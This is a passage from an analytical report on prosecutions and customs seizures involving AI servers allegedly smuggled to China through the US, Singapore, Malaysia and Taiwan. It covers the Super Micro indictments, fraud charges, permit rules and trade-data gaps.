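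It was also odd to find so many AI servers in a warehouse, because they lose value quickly and a genuine cloud company would want them running and earning money. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so the roughly 10,000 servers implied by Epoch AI's count would need about 100 megawatts before cooling. That takes a large data centre and grid connection. OBON had announced only a small data centre in Bangkok, though it could have rented more space, and the alleged false leases would have supported that explanation. Someone could have checked the leases by calling the landlords or asking for electricity bills.

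An earlier internal inquiry also missed the alleged scheme, which was already under way. In 2024, after Super Micro's auditor, EY, resigned, a board member reviewed eleven export transactions. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that she found no evidence that anyone had tried to get around the export controls or knew of any diversion. Eleven is a small sample for a company that size, and the paperwork for a Company-1 order would probably have looked fine anyway, because it was written to pass a review.

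A few days after the August 2025 audit, BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1, and the hold was still in force when prosecutors unsealed the indictment. A hold lets the seller stop a shipment before it leaves the factory, so nobody has to find the right crate at an airport. But this one came three months after the spring surge, when Company-1's imports had already slowed again. If the April pause had lasted, at least $510 million worth of servers, a fifth of everything Company-1 bought, would probably have stayed out of China. A lasting pause in October 2024 would have stopped more, probably most of the $2.5 billion, since Company-1 had been buying less than $100 million worth a quarter a few months earlier.

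BIS itself visited in December 2025. Before the inspectors arrived, Sun and another broker allegedly brought some of the August dummies back out, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and packed the replicas in Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Sun then made false statements to a Commerce Department officer about servers that were already in China.

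It is unclear whether this inspection failed in the same way as the company's audit. Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, has said the scheme deceived federal authorities as well as his own staff. The Justice Department describes the dummies only as an attempt to pass the inspection. BIS kept its hold in place afterwards, and the indictment came about three months later, so even if the dummies fooled the inspectors, they did not restart the shipments. The visit also gave prosecutors footage of a defendant preparing the deception, which probably strengthened the case against Sun considerably.

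### Pleas and denials

Of the three men charged in New York, only Sun has been convicted. On 8 October 2026 he pleaded guilty to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States, to defraud the government and to obstruct justice. The March indictment had contained only the first three.

Liaw pleaded not guilty and was still denying the charges after Sun's plea (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). A judge released him on a $5 million bond and set his trial for 2 November 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling*), but it has since been postponed to March 2027. In June, his lawyer told the court that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena and that the company's response could produce documents useful to the defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s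 US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Liaw is 71 and faces up to 20 years in prison on the most serious count.

Chang's status is less clear. The Justice Department called him a fugitive in March, but Bloomberg reported in May that he too had pleaded not guilty.

Super Micro is not a defendant. In Liang (2026), *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*, the chief executive called the company "a victim of the elaborate schemes" of the accused. The company ended its relationship with all three men. In August it announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, or that the company had sold controlled products to banned buyers. It had also disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policy, and had dismissed some of them.

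That conclusion calls for some caution because the company published few details, and the directors could clear senior managers of knowledge without explaining how the holds were lifted. Mark Newman, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, summed up the message to Gerut as "nothing to see here". The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, has subpoenaed the company for documents about the customer in the indictment. Taiwan has indicted nine people, reportedly including two Super Micro employees, over forged documents for other server exports, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

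Nvidia responded that it maintains strict compliance and provides no support for diverted systems, the Bangladeshi news agency UNB reported. Losing support may inconvenience Chinese buyers, but it evidently did not deter enough of them. A spokesperson also told Bloomberg that Nvidia's checks had led to the prosecution of would-be smugglers, and cited a failed scheme to send chips through Thailand. This was probably the case described in the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, in which three men allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company. If so, it is a fair example of a seller's checks working against outsiders, whereas Company-1 allegedly had help from inside the seller.

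### Singapore charges a fraud on the seller

Singapore's Commercial Affairs Department, the police branch that handles financial crime, has been investigating 22 people and companies since February 2025. It charged three men on 27 February that year. Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie were senior officers of the Aperia group, which included a cloud company. Li Ming allegedly controlled an unrelated company called Luxuriate Your Life. On 2 April 2026, the police charged a fourth person, Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim (Singapore Police Force, *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud*, 2026).

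The case grew that July. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) lists eight fraud charges each against Wei, Woon and Lim. Between November 2023 and February 2025, they allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and the Taiwanese computer maker Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying. Li faces two fraud charges for allegedly telling Super Micro in November 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out, and that he was an employee there. Three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life face related charges, the first against companies in the investigation.

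Breaking American export rules is not in itself a crime in Singapore, so the police needed an offence under local law. The charges fall under five Singapore statutes covering fraud, money laundering, insolvency, computer misuse and company directors' duties, none of which is a customs or export-control law.

American law still matters indirectly to the case because it is why sellers ask buyers to promise that they are the end users. Singapore Law Watch's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* reports that one of the early charges against Wei and Woon concerned such a promise, that the servers would go only to the authorised users. In Singapore, the alleged crime is the false promise itself. The maximum sentence is 20 years per charge, the same as the American maximum for an export violation.

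Charging fraud also lets prosecutors avoid the hardest question in the case, which is where the servers ended up. They have to show that the accused dishonestly misled the suppliers about who would use the servers, but they do not have to trace a machine to a data centre in Shenzhen. K. Shanmugam, then home affairs minister, said in March 2025 that the Dell and Super Micro servers might contain Nvidia chips and had gone on to Malaysia, but that it was not clear whether Malaysia was their final destination, according to The Star's *One more individual with AI chip fraud charged* (2026). The police did not name a later destination when they added charges in 2026.

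The fraud charge gives a customs officer little to act on. A server leaving Singapore for Malaysia with accurate papers may be evidence of a broken promise to Dell, but nobody at the airport would know about the promise.

The suppliers were presumably paid in full, so a defence lawyer could argue that they lost nothing. Prosecutors might answer that the suppliers would have refused the sale if they had known the truth, and that the lie exposed them to penalties in the United States. Evidence from the suppliers will matter either way. In November 2026 Singapore's authorities described Super Micro's cooperation as "limited". The company disputed this and denied ever having sold to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company separately suspected of diversion (Gerut, 2026, *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang’s friend, says Megaspeed was ‘never’ its customer*).

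The 2026 police statements do not include the number of servers. Epoch AI values Aperia's servers at $250 million and Li's at $140 million, and puts the number of H100s at about 10,000 and 5,600. Both work out to exactly $25,000 a chip, so Epoch AI seems to have estimated the chip counts from the dollar values rather than from an inventory. If every server held eight chips, Aperia and Li had about 1,950 servers in total.

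The police did secure property, barring the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seizing about S$1 million in bank accounts, together worth roughly US$44 million. Wei allegedly used S$38 million in criminal proceeds to buy the house between July and October 2024, according to Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*.

The money-laundering charges against Wei, Woon and Lim allege criminal benefits of about S$43 million (US$34 million), which would be a return of roughly 13 percent on $250 million worth of servers. The restrained assets are worth more than the alleged benefits, so a conviction could in principle take away the whole profit even though the police recovered no servers. However, the house may have a mortgage, and barring its sale does not forfeit it.

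The court offered the first three defendants bail of up to S$1 million. Li's lawyer, Wendell Wong, accepted that amount but reserved the right to challenge it later, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud*. As of July 2026, the charges against all four people and the four companies were still allegations.

### What the prosecutions achieved

The chip counts below are Epoch AI's estimates, and the Singapore column combines Aperia with Luxuriate Your Life.

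| | New York | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Servers bought | about $2.5 billion | about $390 million |
| Chips in them | about 80,000 | about 15,600 |
| Alleged or known destination | China, for most of them | Malaysia, then unknown |
| Servers recovered | none announced | none announced |
| Property seized or frozen | none announced | about US$44 million |
| Charged | 3 people | 4 people, 4 companies |
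| Convicted | 1, by guilty plea | none as of July 2026 |
| Alleged conduct ended or curbed | August 2025, by a BIS hold | February 2025, when police brought charges |

FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, called the New York case "a major success" for federal law enforcement. The case ended a very large alleged scheme and brought charges against a senior executive, who might never have been charged after an airport seizure alone. But it stopped much less hardware than Operation Gatekeeper, in which agents detained about $37 million worth of chips and servers. The servers that allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025 were worth about fourteen times as much, and no authority has announced stopping any of them.

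Both investigations closed a source of supply. The BIS hold cut off Company-1 about seven months before the indictment, so investigators could keep working quietly without letting more Super Micro servers reach it. In Singapore, the alleged false promises continued until the month of the first charges, which suggests that the police action ended them. It is harder to tell whether the buyers found other suppliers. Bloomberg described a "rotating cast" of brokers around Company-1, and the March indictment did not charge the broker who allegedly helped Sun with the dummies. Brokers with Chinese customers can look for another front company, and perhaps another server builder. Epoch AI thinks the disruption of several large operations may have reduced the flow, but does not estimate by how much.

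Deterrence may work better on insiders than on dealers. The owner of a shell company can abandon it and start another, but a manager at a server builder has a career and reputation to lose and is much harder for a smuggler to replace. If the charges against Liaw make such insiders less willing to lift a hold, they could prevent more smuggling than seizing a few pallets would. That is speculative while he awaits trial, and the buyers in China face no comparable risk and keep the servers whatever the outcome in court.

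The licence requirement that BIS introduced in November 2026 for Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore means that part of this work now happens before shipment. A licensing officer with no sales target to meet would normally review an order like Company-1's, and might notice that one little-known company wanted a hundred megawatts' worth of servers. But the officer would depend on much the same evidence as Super Micro's compliance team, including the leases.

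## Malaysia's seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2026

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for sending advanced AI chips out of the country or through it. Its customs officers therefore have a rule of their own to enforce, whereas Singapore's police had to charge fraud because breaking American export rules is not a crime there. In 2026, officers at Kuala Lumpur International Airport announced two seizures of goods in transit, totalling 102 servers.

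### Two warehouse checks

At about 4.30 pm on 5 June 2026, a customs enforcement team checked a warehouse in the airport's free trade zone and found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips. The fullest account is *Kastam rampas cip AI, cecair vape methamphetamine nilai RM54.1 juta* (2026), in the Malay-language newspaper Kosmo!. The servers had come from one Asian country under a single air waybill, the transport document for air cargo, and officers believed they were going on to another. The shipper had declared them as computer components. Customs valued them at RM52.92 million (about $13 million), including duties and taxes, according to The Star's *Bid to smuggle AI chips worth RM52mil foiled in KLIA* (2026).

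At about 11.30 am on 15 October, officers found 30 more servers in a warehouse in the same zone, according to *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter drawing on Malaysian news reports. These too had arrived from an Asian country on one waybill. The shipper had described them as electronic components and had no permit for the onward flight. Customs valued them at RM49.5 million, about $12 million.

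The October consignment had fewer than half as many servers as the June one but was worth nearly as much. Its servers averaged about $405,000 each, very close to the black-market price of an eight-chip H100 machine. The June servers averaged only about $180,000, which is what Hsu paid Lenovo for an H100 baseboard without the rest of the server. They may have held older or fewer chips, or customs may have relied on an invoice that understated their value. Officials have not named the chips in either case. If every server held eight, the two consignments contained 816 chips, a little under half the number American agents detained in Operation Gatekeeper.

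Both declarations were vague but not absurd, since a server is made of computer components. To establish an offence, someone had to open the crates and check the chips against a list of technical thresholds.

### The other three attempts

The airport's customs director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, announced the October seizure on the 28th and linked it to a syndicate suspected of five smuggling attempts, including the one in June, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press story. Popular AI dates all five attempts to 2026.

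Almost nothing about the other three cases is public. Aspalila told reporters that at least five cases involved seizures worth more than RM100 million in total but declined to elaborate, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026), which carried Reuters' reporting. The June and October consignments alone add up to RM102.4 million. If the total is only slightly above RM100 million, the other three cases yielded very little, perhaps a few small parcels. But "more than RM100 million" could also loosely describe a much larger sum. The word "attempted" suggests that officers stopped all five, though customs has published no date, quantity or outcome that would confirm it.

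The link between the cases is also only a suspicion so far, and officials have not explained what it rests on.

### Why officers looked, and what happened next

Customs has not said what led its officers to either warehouse. It could have been a tip, a risk profile or an ordinary check, and there is some evidence for the last two.

The airport's officers check warehouses in the zone for many kinds of contraband, so they open some boxes of electronics even when they are looking for drugs or cigarettes. In August 2025 they found 464,000 cigarettes there, declared as "Courier Bags", according to The Star's *Customs Dept seizes illicit ciggies, drugs and e-bikes in multiple cases* (2025). Five days after the June server seizure, they opened six boxes wrapped in black plastic and found vape cartridges, believed to contain methamphetamine, hidden inside computer casings.

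The servers would also have stood out to anyone screening cargo records. If each weighs as much as an H100 server, the 72 machines weigh about 12 tonnes in their packaging, which is a large shipment of "computer components" to arrive on one waybill and leave again for another country. By October, officers also knew how the June shipper had described his goods and which local companies had handled them. The October check therefore seems more likely than the June one to have been targeted, but this is a guess.

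Knowing whether officers made a random check or acted on a tip would help in judging how much they missed. If a random check turned up 72 servers, such shipments were probably common in the zone, and most would have gone through unopened. A seizure based on a tip would be much weaker evidence about other shipments.

In June, officers detained a local freight agent and called in the company that handled the shipment to give a statement. In October, they called in a Malaysian firm that had helped arrange the transport. They had arrested nobody in that case by the time of the announcement. A freight agent can be a useful witness because he may know who paid him and where to send the goods, but he may know little about the buyer. Neither announcement included criminal charges.

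The servers stayed in government custody. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), another Reuters story, reports that the authorities "confiscated" the June consignment, and officers showed a pallet of it to the press. No official has announced a forfeiture or said what the government will do with the servers. Returning them to the country they came from would give the owner another chance to send them to the same buyer.

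In June the customs director at the time, Zulkifli Muhammad, declined to say where the servers had come from, where the chips were made or where they were going, according to Business Today's *Malaysian Customs Foil Attempts To Smuggle Advance Chip Worth US$13 Million* (2026). Aspalila disclosed just as little in October. China seems the most likely destination, given the demand there, but Russia is also possible. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* (2026), an analysis by a company that researches Chinese businesses, found several Chinese firms claiming to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one said it had obtained chips in Malaysia.

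### The permit rule

Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act of 2010 controls goods that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Most of its controls apply to a list of strategic items, which did not include advanced AI chips. But section 12 also covers unlisted goods when there is reason to believe someone may use them for such weapons. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes this as a "catch-all" power. On 14 July 2025 the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry used this power to issue a directive on AI chips, effective the same day.

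The directive's categories resemble the American ones. Category 3U090 covers chips above certain levels of processing performance and performance density, and 4U090 covers computers and assemblies containing them. A company that wants to export these goods or move them through Malaysia must send the ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat an assessment form at least 30 days beforehand. Popular AI reports that the form asks for the chip models, their maker and origin, the next destination, the end user and the intended use. The company must also supply the re-export authorisation from the country of origin, where applicable. The secretariat then decides whether the shipment needs a permit, and if so, the company must obtain one before moving the goods.

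Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a guide from a Malaysian law firm, sets out the penalties. A person who knowingly breaks the rule faces a fine of up to RM10 million, up to ten years in prison, or both, and a company faces a fine of up to RM20 million. The maximums are halved for someone who acted unknowingly. The largest fine is about 40 percent of the value of either consignment, so losing the servers may hurt a smuggling company more than a conviction would.

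The same guide points out that, on a plain reading, the duty to give notice applies only to someone who knows or has reason to suspect that the chips may be used in connection with weapons of mass destruction. A freight agent could argue in court that he thought they were for a chatbot. The false declaration would help prosecutors show that somebody wanted to avoid the controls, but it would not by itself prove that the person suspected a weapons programme. The ministry's later guideline, as Popular AI describes it, tells companies to submit the form whenever their equipment meets the technical specifications or they are unsure whether it does. Zulkifli likewise told reporters that anyone moving controlled chips must give notice. Judges may not accept that broader reading, and the June investigation, which is under section 12, could test it.

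The chips' origin is less of a problem for prosecutors. Rahmat Lim points out that the directive covers any chip above the thresholds, wherever it was made, although the ministry announced the measure as a control on American chips.

#### What changed in the free trade zone

Malaysian customs could seize goods in the zone long before the directive. The cigarette case fell under the Customs Act, which covers imports that evade duty or break a prohibition. Bernama, the national news agency, reported another case in which officers seized 196 kilograms of edible birds' nests that smugglers had falsely declared as transshipment cargo to avoid the import permit. Both groups were bringing goods into Malaysia, and the laws they broke protect the country's revenue and market.

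Malaysia charges no import duty on a server in transit to another country, and it requires no licence to import AI chips anyway. Before July 2025, a dealer could fly an AI server into the zone, describe it accurately and fly it out again without a Malaysian permit. If he lied about the contents, officers could presumably have held the goods over the false declaration, but he could probably have sent them on after correcting the papers. Section 12 already allowed the authorities, in principle, to act against a shipment with a known weapons link, but no rule required officers to check AI chip shipments for such a link.

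The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) explains that smugglers use free zones to hide where a shipment came from. The ministry's guideline applies the directive inside these zones, so goods that, in law, have never entered Malaysia still need the ministry's permission to leave.

The 30-day notice also makes unlawful transit easier to recognise. Air cargo often spends only hours or days at a transit airport, and few honest traders would choose a stopover that required a month's notice if they could ship their servers directly. An officer who finds AI servers in a transit warehouse can ask the secretariat whether anyone gave notice. If nobody did, the officer has grounds to hold them without proving where they are going. American officers had no test this simple before November 2026.

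### American pressure and the data-centre trade

The directive followed months of pressure from Washington. In early March 2025 the trade ministry was checking whether an alleged shipment of chips from Singapore had broken Malaysian law, according to Bernama's *Govt To Determine Any Laws Breached In Alleged Shipment*. Later that month the trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received, to ensure that servers reached the intended data centre and did not "suddenly move to another ship" (Lim 2025, *Malaysia is reportedly tracking the flow of Nvidia chips*). Prosecutors in Los Angeles later alleged that ALX Solutions had sent chips through Malaysian freight forwarders.

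In June 2025 the Malaysian government opened an inquiry into a different kind of evasion. Fortune (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, used Nvidia servers in data centres there to build AI models, and planned to take the models home. The Straits Times reports that Malaysia found no evidence of illicit trade in advanced semiconductors.

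That finding is less reassuring than it sounds. In the Journal's account the chips never left Malaysia, so the story could be entirely true even if no illicit chip trade took place. Malaysian law also does not require data centres to disclose their end users. The inquiry began a month before the directive, when sending the servers on to China would not have required a permit either.

Malaysia has strong reasons to keep importing chips freely. Approved data-centre investment rose from RM1.25 billion in 2021 to RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026, almost 44 percent of all approved investment, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. The directive suits this business model because it regulates only chips leaving the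 country, not imports or rentals. It also lets the government act without enforcing American law. In July 2026 Malaysia notified the World Trade Organization of the measure under its own Strategic Trade Act, citing the security exception in trade law and a UN resolution on weapons proliferation, according to the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026).

The compromise came under strain in November 2026, when suspicion grew around Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, says Megaspeed reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. On 10 November the new trade minister, Johari Ghani, announced that Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence and no foreign government had made a formal request. Three days later his ministry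 clarified that it had not cleared either company. It was asking customs whether any of the chips brought into Malaysia had since left and, if so, whether lawfully.

Customs may struggle to identify AI chip exports from before July 2025, when its permit records begin. For those shipments it has to rely on export declarations, which are of limited use if a dealer declared his servers as electronic components. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of Malaysia.

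Investors reacted before the result was known. YTL Power, whose data-centre arm works with Nvidia, lost RM5.5 billion in market value within days, over fifty times the value of the two seizures. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled. One said that "no lender will touch" a company once the United States starts investigating it. For a legitimate operator, the risk of losing its loans is probably a stronger reason to check its customers than any fine in the Strategic Trade Act, though that risk would matter far less to a syndicate with a few pallets in a warehouse.

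### A $3.2 billion gap in the trade data

Trade statistics offer a rough way to estimate how many servers passed through unnoticed, beyond those in the two seizures, because the same shipment should appear as an export in one country's records and as an import in another's. Juniewicz made this comparison for Epoch AI in September 2026, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a difference of $3.2 billion.

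Smuggling could produce this pattern. A dealer has much more reason to hide AI servers from Malaysian officials, who might share their records with the United States, than from Chinese customs, which does not enforce American export law. The same machine could then leave Kuala Lumpur as "components" and arrive in China as a server.

Such a gap can also arise innocently. Countries generally record imports by where the goods were made, and exports by the last destination the exporter knew of. If a factory in Penang sells an ordinary web server to a dealer in Hong Kong, who resells it in Shenzhen, Malaysia correctly records an export to Hong Kong and China correctly records an import from Malaysia. Resales like this could account for a large amount, since so much of China's electronics trade passes through Hong Kong. One test is whether Malaysia's recorded server exports to Hong Kong are big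 enough to fill the gap.

The two countries can also classify the same goods differently. A machine shipped without its memory or processors might count as computer parts in Malaysia and as a server in China. Freight and insurance, which import values usually include and export values leave out, explain almost none of the difference, because air freight adds only about 0.25 percent to the price of an AI server. Shipments that left in one year and arrived in the next also explain almost none of it, because the comparison covers two years together.

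Countries normally leave goods in transit out of their export figures, so a Taiwanese server that spent a night in the Kuala Lumpur free trade zone should not count as a Malaysian export. If the Chinese importer then gave Malaysia as its origin, perhaps because the flight came from there, the server would add to the gap. That discrepancy would not itself be evidence of smuggling, but the server could still have been smuggled, since the seized servers were on this kind of route. If the importer correctly gave Taiwan as the origin, the server would not appear in the comparison at all. The gap can therefore include lawful trade and omit some smuggling.

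The timing counts slightly against the smuggling explanation. Malaysia required no permit for about three quarters of the period, so dealers had less to gain from lying to its customs service, though they might still have worried about American investigators. But there were plenty of servers to divert. According to Tom's Hardware, Taiwan exported almost $1.9 billion worth of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, half as much as China recorded importing from Malaysia in two years. Juniewicz describes the data as "consistent with" smuggling, which seems about right. The $3.2 billion gap probably includes a good deal of smuggling, but it is not a measure of the value of smuggled chips.

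The two seizures were worth about $25 million, or 0.8 percent of the gap. The trade data end in 2025, before the seizures, and the permit rule may have pushed traffic to other airports in the meantime, so this percentage is not an interception rate. If the whole gap was smuggling and it continued at the same pace, about $1.3 billion in smuggled goods would have passed through in the first ten months of 2026, and officers would have stopped just under 2 percent of it. The two seizures would amount to a tenth of the traffic only if traffic had fallen to about $250 million over those ten months, less than a fifth of its earlier level.

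## Taiwan's case of 130 servers: 74 delivered, 56 stopped

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, indicted employees of Nvidia, Super Micro and several Taiwanese companies over 130 servers containing B300s, chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached buyers in China and 56 never left Taiwan, an interception rate of 43 percent. There is no comparable rate for Malaysia, because officials there have announced what they seized but nobody knows how much got past them.

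The account is still an allegation. The charges were awaiting court review in early December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Prosecutors Charge Eight Over Alleged Diversion of 130 Servers*.

### How the order got through

According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), a Taiwanese company that wanted B300 servers had to satisfy both Super Micro and Nvidia. The buyer had to be on Nvidia's whitelist, document who would use the servers and for what, and agree not to resell them. For an order of more than eight servers, staff from both companies also had to inspect the site.

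The buyer was Flying Tiger Technology, a server dealer. Its president and the man who actually controlled it are both surnamed Chen. In February 2025 they allegedly decided to resell AI servers for profit, took control of a company in Japan to use as a transfer point, and got Flying Tiger onto the whitelist. By July they knew of a Chinese buyer and began recruiting people who could get a large order approved. 葉 (2026), in *輝達伺服器流入中國手法曝！機房、文件全造假 9人分工騙審查*, a report for the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, sets out who allegedly did what:

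- Lin, a sales manager at Super Micro's Taiwan branch, explained the review process so that Flying Tiger could prepare its documents. He also put the company in touch with Chang, a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, who could request an allocation of servers.
- Lu, the chief executive of Albatron, one of Super Micro's distributors, arranged for Flying Tiger to buy through Albatron. Albatron even advanced the money, which kept Super Micro from examining where Flying Tiger's funds came from.
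- Tsai, a project manager at the data-centre operator Chief Telecom, helped to make it look as though Flying Tiger had rented enough space there.

On 8 September 2025, Flying Tiger's president filled in a statement that his company was the end user, would install the servers in Taiwan and would not re-export them to anyone under US sanctions. Two days later the inspectors visited Chief Telecom. Chang, Lin and Lu went along, with other Nvidia and Super Micro employees who knew nothing of the plan. Flying Tiger presented a price quotation from Chief Telecom as its lease.

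The space it had actually rented was far too small. A B300 server draws roughly 14 kilowatts at full load, so 130 of them would need about 1.8 megawatts before cooling. Anyone who compared that figure with the power supply in the contract should have noticed the problem. But Chang allegedly told Nvidia that the verification was complete, and Super Micro then agreed to sell all 130 servers. EconoTimes reports that some Super Micro staff received bonuses worth tens of thousands of dollars.

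The inspection took place before any servers had arrived, so the group did not need dummy machines like those in the American case against Super Micro's co-founder. It only had to convince the inspectors, whose own colleagues were allegedly helping the group, that an inadequate room was adequate.

### Four batches delivered, one stopped

Flying Tiger took the servers in three lots. The first was two servers. Their original buyer could not pay, and Lu allegedly found another buyer in China. The second lot was 64 servers for a different Chinese buyer. Lu heard about this buyer from a man named Wang, the head of a trading company called Long Wins. Wang had learned of the servers from a Super Micro sales manager, also named Wang, who is also among the accused. The group delivered these 66 servers in three batches. According to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026),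 an Associated Press story, 50 went through Indonesia and 16 directly to China.

The third lot was another 64 servers. Eight went to Japan, then Hong Kong, then mainland China. The other 56 were supposed to follow them to Japan, but Taiwanese customs stopped them. All of this happened in the roughly eight months between the site inspection and 20 May 2026. On that date, the Coast Guard photographed Super Micro servers in a Keelung warehouse, and the picture was published with Taipei Times' *Tech execs held in China chip smuggling case*.

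葉 (2026) reported in *快訊／海削6.8億！74台輝達B300走私中國 檢起訴9人最重求刑6年* that customs officers noticed irregularities in the last shipment and demanded an export permit for "strategic high-tech commodities", Taiwan's term for goods with possible military uses. It is unclear what the irregularities were. Taiwan News reported in May that the suspects had played down the technology in their customs declarations, and prosecutors later alleged that some of the group had also made up website material and export application documents.

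三立新聞網's *盜賣晶片藏鏡人／輝達美超微台灣高層涉盜賣 中國3藏鏡人身分曝光* (2026), from a Taiwanese television news site, reports that the case began differently, when prosecutors came across the servers by accident while investigating drug smuggling. Both accounts could be true. The customs query would explain why the servers stayed in Taiwan, and the drug inquiry would explain how the case reached prosecutors and the Coast Guard, which also investigates smuggling on land. But if the drug investigators tipped off customs, the stop is weaker evidence that routine screening works.

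The permit requirement covered shipments to Japan as well, so an officer only had to show that the servers were controlled goods without a permit, not that they were going on to China. Malaysia's rule has the same advantage.

The earlier failures are harder to explain, because the same permit rule presumably covered the 16 servers that went straight to China and the 50 that went through Indonesia. Size does not fully explain them either. Based on the packaged weight of an H100 server, the last 56 machines would total about 9.5 tonnes, which is conspicuous, but the 50 for Indonesia had probably left in only one or two batches. Most likely, the earlier shipments got through because officers did not recognise the goods from their declarations. One of the accused, Yu, runs a customs clearance company, and a professional broker's filings may attract fewer questions than a stranger's.

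Even for the 56 stopped servers, it is an inference that they were bound for China. Their papers named a company in Japan, and exporting them to a genuine user there would not have been diversion. Prosecutors can point out that the defendants controlled a company in Japan and that eight servers from the same lot had just reached China by that route.

### From the warehouse up to Nvidia

Prosecutors sought to detain the first three suspects on 21 May. Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026) called it Taiwan's first crackdown on semiconductor smuggling. The suspects were Yu and two people surnamed Wang and Chen, apparently the customs broker, the trader and Flying Tiger's president, respectively. Early reports mentioned "dozens" of servers, and the indictment later put the number stopped at 56. These are separate from the 50 servers that went through Indonesia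 without being stopped.

On 29 June investigators searched 12 places, including the offices of Super Micro, Albatron and Chief Telecom, and questioned six people, according to TechNews' *檢調擴大偵辦 AI 伺服器走私中港澳案，搜索青雲、是方與美超微台灣分公司* (2026). *Taiwan raids Super Micro office as Nvidia chip smuggling investigation widens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Super Micro's shares fell more than nine percent on the news. On 24 July investigators searched Chang's office and home, and a judge ordered his detention. Seven people were then in custody, according to TechNews' *內鬼抓到了！涉嫌走私輝達高階 AI 晶片至中國，輝達經理羈押禁見* (2026).

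Investigators started with the people who moved the crates and worked back to the people who had approved the sale. They reached a manager at Nvidia about two months after the first detentions.

News reports differ on whether prosecutors charged eight people or nine. Eight face charges over the exports: Chang, Lin, Lu, Tsai, Yu, Flying Tiger's president and the two Wangs. The ninth is Ho, a friend of Lin who heads an electronics company. He allegedly issued four false invoices that helped drain about NT$39 million ($1.2 million) from Albatron. Lin and Lu also face charges in that case. The other Chen, who controlled Flying Tiger, is still at large, and prosecutors have not indicted him.

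Prosecutors put the illicit gains from the 74 delivered servers at $21.2 million, or about $287,000 each. Taiwan News valued each server at NT$10 million, about $316,000. That seems low for a machine with eight B300s, but even if the real price was 50% higher, the gains would be about 60% of the price. The authorities have seized about $457,000 and NT$39.3 million in suspected criminal proceeds, roughly $1.7 million in total, though some of that may come from the invoice case.

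### Charging the lies instead of the export

The eight people face charges of breach of trust and forgery, neither of which is an export offence. As in Singapore, breaking American export rules is not in itself a crime in Taiwan.

Taiwan has its own export controls, but violating them is a crime only in a narrow set of cases. The Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export strategic goods. Exporting them without one can bring up to five years in prison, mostly when they go to places on a list of restricted areas. In most other cases, the penalty is a fine or a suspension of trading rights. China has generally been on the list only for certain goods, mainly chipmaking equipment. These limits would explain why prosecutors built their case on the false documents, even though customs could stop the servers for lack of a permit.

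The Foreign Trade Act can still be a serious matter for a company. Taiwan's High Court (臺灣高等法院) dismissed appeals by prosecutors and by GIGAIPC, a computer maker in the Gigabyte group, in a case under the Act that arose from the conduct of one of the company's sales managers. The court considered that the company had to set up export-control procedures, train its staff and audit its own compliance. All nine defendants in the Keelung case are individuals.

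Roughly, a person commits breach of trust when they manage someone else's affairs and harm them for unlawful gain. The offence fits the accused insiders, who allegedly helped a customer deceive their own employers. Yu and Tsai owed no such duty to Nvidia or Super Micro, so prosecutors presumably treat them as accomplices.

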